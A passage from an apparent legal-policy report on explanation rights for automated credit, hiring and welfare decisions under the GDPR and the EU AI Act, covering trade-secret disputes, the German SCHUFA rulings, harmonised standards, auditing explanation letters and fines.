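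An average-recipient test largely answers this objection. The bank would have to write a letter that a typical recipient could understand and use, but it would not be responsible for whether each person did. EU consumer law already judges many commercial practices by their effect on an average consumer. Article 12(1) of the GDPR also takes the audience into account by requiring particular care with information addressed to a child. In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms, where appropriate, to test how their communications affect customers. The duty is not specific to explanations of AI, but it shows that a regulator can make firms responsible for comprehension without requiring every customer to understand.

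An average comprehension rate can hide poor understanding among the people who need the explanation most. Suppose 85% of the people who receive a welfare office's letters understand them, but only 40% do among those who learned the language as adults. If the office knows it writes to many such people, it should test its letters on them separately and, if necessary, offer a translation or a conversation.

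The right also belongs to the individual. In CK's case, the Austrian court asked whether she herself, rather than most customers, could understand how the agency had reached its prediction. A deployer can test its standard letter on typical recipients and also explain the decision again, in different words, to anyone who writes back that they do not understand it. If it just sends the same letter again, good test results from other readers will not help it much.

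## Settling disputes over trade secrets

An applicant who doubts a bank's explanation of a credit decision needs to see how the bank turned her data into a score, but the bank may treat that as a trade secret. Many disputes over the quality of an explanation therefore become disputes over secrecy. According to slides on German credit scoring by Blasek (2025), people usually get plenty of general information, their scores and a rough name for the method, such as "logistic regression", a standard formula for estimating probabilities. They do not learn which individual facts counted or how much, so they cannot check whether the explanation fits the score.

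The second half of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* settles who rules on a claim of secrecy but gives little guidance on how to decide it.

### Who decides what stays secret

A 2016 EU directive defines a trade secret as information that people in the trade do not generally know and cannot easily obtain, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula will often qualify, but a company with a trade secret still owes an explanation under the GDPR. Recital 63 protects trade secrets against the right of access, but adds that the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information".

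The CJEU set out a procedure for applying this principle. A controller that believes the information it owes the person contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU borrowed this procedure from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a 2023 judgment about evidence in a civil lawsuit.

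A company therefore cannot decide its own secrecy claim, and a national legislature cannot decide such claims in advance. Austrian law excluded access "as a rule" where it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because EU law requires case-by-case balancing and a member state cannot dictate the result.

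Giving a secret to an authority does not make it public, because the authority's staff owe a duty of professional secrecy. For lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, the 2016 directive lets courts restrict who sees documents, limit access to hearings and publish redacted judgments. But at least one person from each side, and that side's lawyer, must keep access. These rules do not quite fit CK's case, because the agency wanted to keep the secret from CK herself. The Vienna court asked what rights CK should have if only the judge saw the material, and the CJEU did not specify any. She may have to rely on a judge to check documents she cannot comment on.

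The judgment covers CK's value on each factor and the intervals behind those values in less detail than the other items on the expert's list. Suppose the agency gives 30 points to people aged 25 to 34 and 45 points to people aged 35 to 44. If CK is 30, her value is 30 points and her interval is 25 to 34. A complete list of intervals and points for every factor would reveal the scoring system itself, but CK's own entries reveal only a small part of it. The agency could show her those entries and keep the rest secret. No court has endorsed this division, but it fits the CJEU's advice to choose, wherever possible, a way of communicating personal data that does not infringe other people's rights.

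### The German SCHUFA rulings of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, decided four cases brought by people who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each of them their stored data and a table of the scores it had reported to companies about them in the previous twelve months. The table included a risk rating for each *data type*, meaning a group of facts such as past payment defaults, recent credit applications or the length of a person's credit history.

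All these figures explained very little. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one man's table, which gave probabilities between 2.13% and 22.43% that he would meet his obligations, all for enquiries from the same bank. SCHUFA did not explain the differences. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his request for an explanation of the calculation. In October 2025 the higher regional court in Dresden partly reversed that decision and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted its criteria.

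SCHUFA won all four appeals. The Federal Court set aside the Dresden judgments as far as they went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. But in its written reasons, the court rejected SCHUFA's argument, made in general terms, that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each data type and how it weighed those ratings against each other.

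An explanation at this level does not have to reveal the formula. A competitor who learned that past defaults counted more than recent credit applications would still not know how many points a default costs. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also requires the judge to weigh specific information, which a general claim of secrecy does not provide. The ruling is a considerable change from 2014, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep its weights secret.

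The claimants still have to show that a score determined a decision. German courts had made this very difficult. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg put the burden of proof on the person and did not require the credit agency to help, because the agency can't see how its customers make decisions any more than the person can. According to Rijo, the Federal Court named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. It now presumes that the score led to the refusal if SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company turned the person down shortly afterwards. SCHUFA can probably still rebut this, for instance by showing that the company rejects everyone without a permanent job.

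The Dresden court has to decide for each score whether it determined a contract. The claimants must rewrite two of their requests, which the Federal Court found too vague. It is also unclear whether SCHUFA must explain the "base score", which it calculates only for consumers themselves. If no company receives that score, there may be no decision to explain.

Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, thinks these rulings raise the hurdles for consumers, while Pfitzer thinks they make proof much easier. Both descriptions are fair, because the claimants are worse off than under the Dresden judgments, but anyone who would have had to sue in Nuremberg is better off.

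Three weeks before the rulings, *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) accused the German civil courts of continuing "business as usual" after three CJEU judgments on credit agencies in 2023 and 2025. Janal argued that most had found new arguments for their position instead of reconsidering it, and so had failed in their task of making EU law effective. The Federal Court has since answered part of this criticism by easing the burden of proof and rejecting the blanket secrecy plea. But three years after SCHUFA's letters, the four claimants still have no final ruling on what SCHUFA must explain.

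Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can learn about the weighting only after a score has harmed them. This limit follows fairly closely from the GDPR, because its right to an explanation concerns automated decisions, and a score that no company has used is not yet a decision. However, Article 15(1)(h) applies "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a wider right. In practice, the limit means that someone about to look for a flat can check the data SCHUFA holds on her but cannot find out which doubtful entry matters most until a landlord has turned her down.

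SCHUFA began moving to a new score in spring 2026, and a new German provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November. Hubrig argues that the rulings will still matter because they interpret the GDPR and not just SCHUFA's old formula.

### Copying and gaming

Companies keep weights secret mainly because competitors could use them to copy the system without paying for the data and research behind it, and because applicants could use them to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

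The bank's fullest letter to the refused applicant shows that copying is a real risk. She was 42 points short. The letter stated that her missed payment had cost her 50 points, and that she would have got the loan with €1,050 more a month or seven more years at her address. A competitor who guesses that the bank simply adds up points, and that these were the smallest sufficient changes, can work out the rule:

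> 42 ÷ 10.5 = 4 points for each €100 of monthly income
>
> 42 ÷ 7 = 6 points for each year at her address
>
> 458 − (4 × 24) − (6 × 2) + 50 = 400 points to start with

The bank can prevent this with little harm to the applicant. It could leave out the 50 points and write that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, or that an income of €3,500 or ten years at her address "would have been enough". These statements are all true, but a competitor would learn only the minimum each fact could be worth. The applicant might aim for an income €50 a month higher than she needs.

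A competitor would learn much less from one letter if the model were complex. Günther and colleagues criticised counterfactuals for revealing so little about such models, but this also protects the company. A competitor that collected thousands of letters might imitate the model, though it would still lack the repayment records the company used to build and test it.

How serious gaming is depends on which fact the applicant learns. An applicant who learns that missed payments lower her score, and then pays her bills on time, has done what the bank wants. If she learns that ten years at her address would have been enough, she might write "ten" on her next form, but the bank can ask for proof. The harder cases involve facts that people can change honestly without becoming more reliable. For example, SCHUFA's data types include credit card applications in the past year, so someone could delay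 an application just to improve her score. If enough people did this, the number of applications would become a weaker predictor.

The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud control. If a welfare office reveals the income at which it starts checking claims, some people will report an income just below it. A legislature could restrict explanations for this reason. Without such a law, a private company has to show that the information is a trade secret or that disclosing it would infringe someone else's rights, and a general fear that people will game the system is unlikely to be enough.

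### Whether the procedure works for Article 86

Article 86 does not mention trade secrets or provide a procedure for disputes about them. A court could still use the CJEU's procedure, since the CJEU took it from a case that was not about access requests. In that case, it relied on the Charter right to an effective remedy, which also applies beyond the GDPR.

The duty to hand over the trade secret is harder to apply under the AI Act, because the CJEU derived it from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The Act also has no obvious counterpart to the data protection authority. It does not clearly let a market surveillance authority decide what an affected person may see, so she would probably have to go to court.

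Article 86 may let a deployer keep less secret than the GDPR does, a reading at least as plausible as the opposite one. Under Article 86(2), the deployer would have to name a law that allows it to withhold the information. The 2016 directive is a poor candidate, because it treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful where EU law requires it.

Secrecy should also matter less often under Article 86, which requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer can write that a gap in a candidate's employment lowered her score, and that its recruiters rarely interview people with such scores, without revealing any of the model's weights. The candidate can also request the score itself under the GDPR's right of access, even if a recruiter made the decision. The CJEU treated the agency's credit profile of CK as her personal data, and the same reasoning should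 cover a hiring score.

When secrecy does matter, the secret will often belong to the provider. An employer may have promised not to disclose how a hiring tool works, so its contract with the provider should allow the employer to give the provider's information to a court or authority.

### Steps for a deployer that wants to withhold something

The first five steps follow the GDPR procedure as far as possible. They also make sense for an explanation under Article 86 alone, except that the withheld material would then normally go to a court.

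1. Write the complete explanation as if nothing were secret, then mark the items to withhold. Check each one against the definition of a trade secret. If the bank's website states how long a missed payment counts, the bank cannot call that secret.
2. Look for a way to tell the person what she needs while revealing less. The bank could round its figures up or show her only her own entries in a table of points. If she cannot understand or contest the decision without an item, expect to have to disclose it.
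3. Send everything else on time. The GDPR normally allows one month, and a dispute about one figure does not justify delaying the rest of the letter.
4. Tell her what is missing, why, and who can review it. In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR at the very least by not giving sufficient reasons why it could not provide the information. The bank could write:

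> We have not told you how many points we give for incomes other than yours, because competitors could use these figures to copy our scoring system. You can ask the data protection authority or a court to examine the figures and decide whether you may see them.

5. Give the authority or court the unredacted explanation, the log of the decision and the reasons why disclosing each marked item would cause harm. The CJEU did not make clear whether a controller must do this immediately or only once the person objects. Its wording favours doing so immediately, so a cautious bank would contact the authority when it sends the letter. It should at least have the file ready.
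6. If the authority or court orders disclosure, write the new information into an explanation the person can follow. The formula alone would still not be enough.

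## Auditing and enforcing explanation duties

When a bank explains why it refused credit, usually only the applicant reads the explanation. The AI Act provides for checks on the scoring system and its manual, but it does not require anyone to read a sample of the explanation letters. A bank that wants to know whether its letters are good has to audit them itself.

### Who checks what

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 13. For nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Under Annex VI, it reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then puts a CE mark on the product. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU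 AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, writes that providers do not have to publish these assessments.

Providers of biometric systems sometimes need an independent assessor, chiefly where no harmonised standard covers their product. The provider of a hiring tool does not need one, and Annex VI does not require it to show its manual to a recruiter before declaring that the manual is comprehensible.

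| Explanation | Check before use | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions for use | The provider's own conformity assessment | Market surveillance authority |
| Deployer's explanation under Article 86 | None | Market surveillance authority or a court, usually after a complaint |
| Controller's explanation under the GDPR | None | Data protection authority or a court, usually after a complaint |

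For a bank's credit-scoring system, the market surveillance authority will normally be the national financial supervisor. Article 74 lets these authorities demand a provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if they need it to assess the system and other tests have proved insufficient. Under Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can ask for a technical test of a system when the documents are not enough.

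Authorities may not use these powers often. Wachter doubts they will have the time or resources to test providers' claims and audit systems systematically. She was writing about providers who claim their systems are not high-risk, but checking whether a manual is correct would take at least as much work.

### Who decides what a good explanation is

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement. A standard that only required the manual to have a section on accuracy could therefore protect a provider whose section is useless. An authority can still find that the system breaches Article 13, and Article 79 lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard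 as a possible reason.

Wachter argues that the standards are unlikely to settle what quality requires. For transparency, their drafters would have to answer questions such as "What is a good explanation?" and "What criteria should be disclosed?" These are questions about values, while standards bodies usually deal with technical matters. Wachter thinks they have neither the expertise nor the democratic legitimacy to answer them. Civil society groups take part in the working groups only as observers without a vote. Most members represent industry, so providers help write the rules and then certify their own compliance.

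The Commission has some control over the standards. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said that seven of its officials follow the drafting committee's work as observers. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Before citing a standard, the Commission will assess whether it guarantees the protection the Act requires. It could refuse to cite a standard that was only a checklist on that ground, since Article 13(2) requires instructions to be correct and comprehensible as well as complete.

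The Commission would have more difficulty objecting to a standard that told providers to explain outputs "appropriately" and left the details to them. It considers itself not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content if the drafters followed the proper procedure and the content matches the legislation. A vague standard might meet both conditions.

The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports a request for more openness about how the standards are developed. The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which alleged that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The group had asked the Commission whom the experts work for, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing this. In a letter to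 the Commission's president, the Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but considered that important issues remained.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend independent assessment to the other areas of Annex III, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether enough assessors are available. Wachter's claim that the Act's binding text offers no way to make independent assessment mandatory later is therefore wrong, or at least too strong. Evidence that manuals pass providers' self-assessments and then fail in use would be a good reason for the Commission to extend independent assessment.

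Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a different remedy in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). They preferred *ethical disclosure by default*, under which a standard would prescribe minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to the system's use could decide what is acceptable. Standards bodies could instead answer the hard questions about values themselves, but this would raise the problem of legitimacy. They could also look for an existing consensus, but this might create a false sense of safety and leave the hard questions to developers.

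For the hiring tool, such a standard might require the provider to publish how often the three facts on its explanation page are the ones that lowered the score most. An employer could then compare two products, and a works council could object to the worse one. The drafters would not have to decide whether 88% is good enough, only how to run the test, which is the kind of question they are used to. But published figures help only people who have some choice. A job applicant cannot choose the employer's software, so someone still has to set a minimum on her behalf.

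In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) object to relying on explanations at all. They distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders see the original material, from explanation, in which the organisation under scrutiny chooses what to tell them. They argue that explanations can be manipulated because there is "no external check" on whether they are valid and accurate. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Victims who challenged the system learned that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, and officials reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so".

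Busuioc and colleagues were analysing the draft Act. The adopted Act added Article 86, which requires another explanation from the organisation that made the decision, so their objection applies to it too. They accept that raw material is harder to read, but point out that journalists, researchers and campaign groups can examine it on the public's behalf. That works better for a scoring system than for an applicant's file, which a bank cannot give to a newspaper. However, the bank could publish the results of an audit of its letters without identifying anyone.

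### What the standards and guidelines contain so far

The standard most relevant to explanations is EN 18229, which still exists only as a set of drafts (hence the prefix "prEN"). Its first part originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229*, a page from the Serbian standards institute. The drafting committee has since split it into three:

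| Part | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted for comment on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Still a draft in November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |

The dates for logging and human oversight come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by a German engineering association, still described the transparency part as a draft on 3 November.

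Anyone who looks for transparency rules in prEN 18229-1, CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), will find a document about logging. It groups the events that a system should log by purpose: analysing risks, detecting substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale and helping the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes follow Article 12 of the Act, and none of them is explaining a decision to the person affected. Some of the same records may help with that anyway, but a bank should ask the provider whether the logs will let it reconstruct an earlier refusal, rather than assume they will because they comply with the standard.

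The transparency part will matter most for the manual. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, this part contains "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Neither that description nor VDE's account mentions a minimum level of accuracy or comprehension for explanations. Even if the final version includes one, it will not apply to the bank's letters, because the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act but not Article 86. Following these standards will therefore not create a presumption that a letter to an applicant complies.

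A provider cannot rely on a presumption of conformity until the European Commission has reviewed and cited the relevant standard. The review comes after the standard is published, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, reports that by July 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published a standard on quality management, EN 18286, but were still developing the three parts of EN 18229 and the standard on conformity assessment.

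Haste may also affect the content of the standards. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the earlier round of national comments and voting is positive, and the committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. If a consumer group asks for a comprehension test in the transparency standard and the draft takes this route, the published standard will not contain one.

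The Commission could fill the gap itself by adopting *common specifications*, which create the same presumption as harmonised standards. Article 41 of the Act allows this where the standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. In October 2026, the Commission proposed wider changes to EU standard-setting that would clarify when it can use this option, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

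The Commission's guidelines do not supply a threshold either. Its draft guidelines on "transparency obligations" concern Article 50 of the Act. They cover telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at certain AI-generated content, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. A company could follow them and still send rejected applicants a useless explanation. The planned guidelines on complying with the high-risk rules would be a better place for a threshold.

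### The case for checking only that an explanation exists

Without a threshold, an authority might reasonably prefer to check only whether the explanation exists and covers the required items. This takes little effort, since a simple program can check 10,000 letters in an afternoon, and two auditors will nearly always agree on the result. The result is also predictable, and a company that can be fined for a breach should not have to guess what an inspector in Lisbon or Vienna will find "meaningful". A presence check can also uncover serious failures, such as applicants who asked for an explanation and never received one.

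A company that can predict what an inspector will check can pass without explaining anything. Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank for answering a customer too generally, but an inspector who checked only for a reply would have passed the bank.

Checking whether an explanation is accurate need not cost much more than checking whether it is present. If a bank's rejection letter states that a higher income would have led to approval, a program can rerun the application with that income and check whether the decision changes. Provided the bank has kept the right records, this takes little longer than searching the letter for the word "income", and the result is the same whoever runs the test. Testing whether readers understand a letter costs much more and involves more judgement, but a company can test each template instead of each letter.

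### An audit in two layers

It makes sense to keep the presence check and add a performance test. The auditor checks the documents first, because nobody can replay a decision if the bank has no record of the data behind it.

| | Documents | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Every item in Article 13(3) has an entry, and the manual belongs to the version in use | Rerunning the provider's test gives the stated accuracy, and staff who have read the manual handle sample scores correctly |
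| Explanations to affected people | Everyone entitled to an explanation received one on time, and it covers the required items | The stated changes alter the decision, the letter matches the logs and staff notes, and readers find planted errors |

The bank should choose an auditor who did not help write the letters. The deployer can partly audit the instructions for use itself by comparing their figures with its own results.

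An auditor checking the bank's explanation letters should draw the sample from its record of requests, because a sample of letters already sent would miss any requests the bank ignored. Where the bank owes an explanation without a request, the auditor should sample from its record of decisions.

If a log is missing, the auditor should keep the case in the sample and count it as a failure. Otherwise, a bank could improve its audit results by losing the records of its worst decisions.

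### One hundred letters

Suppose a bank automatically refused 6,000 loans last year and sent each applicant a letter stating at least one change that would have led to approval. An auditor randomly samples 100 letters. All 100 contain an explanation that covers the required items, so the bank passes the presence check.

The auditor then restores the model version that made each decision, enters the applicant's original data and confirms that the system refuses the loan. When the auditor enters the change stated in the letter, the system approves the loan in 88 cases and still refuses it in 12. If a letter offers several changes, the auditor tests each separately and fails the letter if any of them does not lead to approval.

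The rate for the sample is 88%, but another 100 letters might have given a slightly different figure. The *Wilson interval* estimates the range in which the rate for all 6,000 letters plausibly lies:

> [ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the rate in the sample (0.88), n is the number of letters (100) and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The result is about 80% to 93%. If auditors repeated the exercise many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

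The auditor can conclude that the bank probably sent about 720 letters with a false statement last year, though the sample is compatible with any number from about 420 to 1,190. Few of the applicants who received these letters are likely to have complained, because the letters looked plausible and only the bank could test them. A low number of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that the letters were true.

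Each of the 12 false letters very probably also breaches the GDPR, and the bank should correct all of them. The accuracy of the other 88 letters does not help an applicant who was told to earn €3,450 a month but would still have been refused at that income.

Next, the auditor should look for a pattern in the false letters. Suppose the bank updated its model in March but calculated the changes with the old version until May. Nine of the 15 sampled letters from March and April are false, compared with three of the other 85, so the average of 88% describes neither group well. The bank should replay every letter from those two months and write again to the people it misled. The other three false letters need a separate investigation.

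The auditor cannot conclude that the other 88 letters are good. The replay tested one kind of statement, so these letters may still misstate where the data came from, omit an important fact or confuse their readers. A successful replay also does not show that the stated change was sensible to mention. A bank could score 100% by telling everyone that they would have got the loan with an income of €20,000 a month. The auditor should therefore also record how far each stated change exceeds the smallest one that would have worked.

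When a loan officer made the decision, the auditor also has to compare the letter with the officer's notes from the time.

If the bank had set itself a minimum of 95%, it would clearly have failed, because even the top of the interval is lower. With a minimum of 90%, a sample of 100 would be too small to show whether the bank had met it, and the auditor would need about 1,000 letters to show that a rate of 88% falls short. Even if all 100 replays had succeeded, up to about 3% of the year's letters could still be false, which would affect around 180 people.

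For this test, though, the bank does not need a pass mark or a sample. A computer can rerun the automated decision with every stated change before the bank sends the letter, and the bank can hold back any letter whose stated change would not have altered the decision. A bank that accepts a pass rate of 88% is therefore choosing to send false letters. The bank does need a percentage when it tests whether readers understand its letters, because readers differ.

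### Which evidence to keep

An auditor, an authority or a court can only test what the organisation has kept. For each decision, a deployer should aim to have:

| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The request and the reply, with dates | Whether the person received an explanation on time |
| The data the system used, with their sources | Whether the letter names the right facts |
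| The output, the threshold and the model version | Whether a replay reproduces the decision |
| A working copy of that version, or a right to have the provider run it | Whether the stated changes would have altered the decision |
| Notes that staff made at the time | What people contributed to the decision |
| Information withheld as secret, with the reasons | Whether the deployer was entitled to withhold it |

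The bank should also keep the manual that applied at the time, the results of any comprehension tests and a record of what it did about failures. A test that revealed a problem may embarrass the bank in a dispute, but a bank that found the March error and corrected its letters is in a better position than one that never checked for errors.

Article 26 of the AI Act normally requires deployers to keep logs for six months. That is much too short for disputes like CK's, which went on for years. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but it will not contain the bank's letters or the applicant's data.

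The GDPR, however, forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. A bank can justify keeping the file on a refusal until the applicant can no longer bring a claim, provided it restricts access to the file and deletes it afterwards. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the contract should require the provider to keep old versions of the model for the same period.

### Complaints

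Anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, including a person who received an empty explanation under Article 86. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not expressly entitle the person to a decision on it or to a better explanation. Wachter welcomes Article 85 as one of the individual rights that Parliament added to what was originally a product safety law. She also counts Article 99(10) among these rights. It requires judicial remedies and due process when an authority uses its power to impose penalties, but it mainly protects the company facing a fine.

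A complaint under the GDPR is stronger. The data protection authority must investigate it to an appropriate extent and inform the person of the outcome. If the authority does not handle the complaint, or does not update the person within three months, they can take the authority to court. They can also sue the controller directly and claim compensation for damage. Someone who has rights under both laws should therefore normally start with the GDPR, as CK did.

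Consumer organisations may be better placed than individuals to show that letters are false. Article 110 of the AI Act lets them enforce it through representative actions, in which one organisation sues on behalf of many people. An organisation that collected a few hundred letters from the same bank might notice that applicants with nearly identical data had received incompatible explanations.

### Fines

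Article 99 of the AI Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 86. In the 2024 text, paragraph 4 lists the duties that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 86. It also omits Article 13, but it includes Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 13.

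| Breach | Highest fine | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider breaches Article 13 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Article 99(4) AI Act, through Article 16 |
| Deployer breaches Article 26 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Article 99(4) AI Act |
| Deployer breaches Article 86 | No amount in the Act | National penalties under Article 99(1) AI Act |
| Company gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | Article 99(5) AI Act |
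| Controller breaches the GDPR right to an explanation | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Article 83(5) GDPR |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, except that under the AI Act small and medium-sized companies get the lower one. A provider with a turnover of €5 million would therefore face a fine of at most €150,000 for a defective manual. The Omnibus amended the Act in 2026, so anyone calculating a possible fine should use the consolidated text. For Annex III systems, breaches of Articles 13 and 26 cannot be fined until those duties begin to apply in December 2027.

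The right in Article 86 is still enforceable despite this gap. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for infringements of the Act by operators, which include deployers. But the penalties may include warnings and other non-monetary measures, so the same empty explanation could lead to a fine in one country and a warning in another. Each country also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, such as a welfare office that stops someone's benefit.

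An authority could sometimes address a poor explanation letter indirectly, through Article 26. If the hiring tool's manual instructs employers to check the facts that lowered a score and save them with the application, an employer that doesn't do so breaches its Article 26 duty to follow the instructions. It will probably also be unable to explain the rejection. The authority can then fine the employer under Article 99(4) for the missing record, though not for the poor letter. Providers who write precise instructions about explanations therefore make their customers' duties easier to enforce.

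The Act also treats a false explanation more severely when it goes to an authority. An employer that invents a reason in a letter to a candidate faces only whatever penalty national law provides for breaching Article 86. If it repeats that reason when the authority asks about the case, the fine can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.
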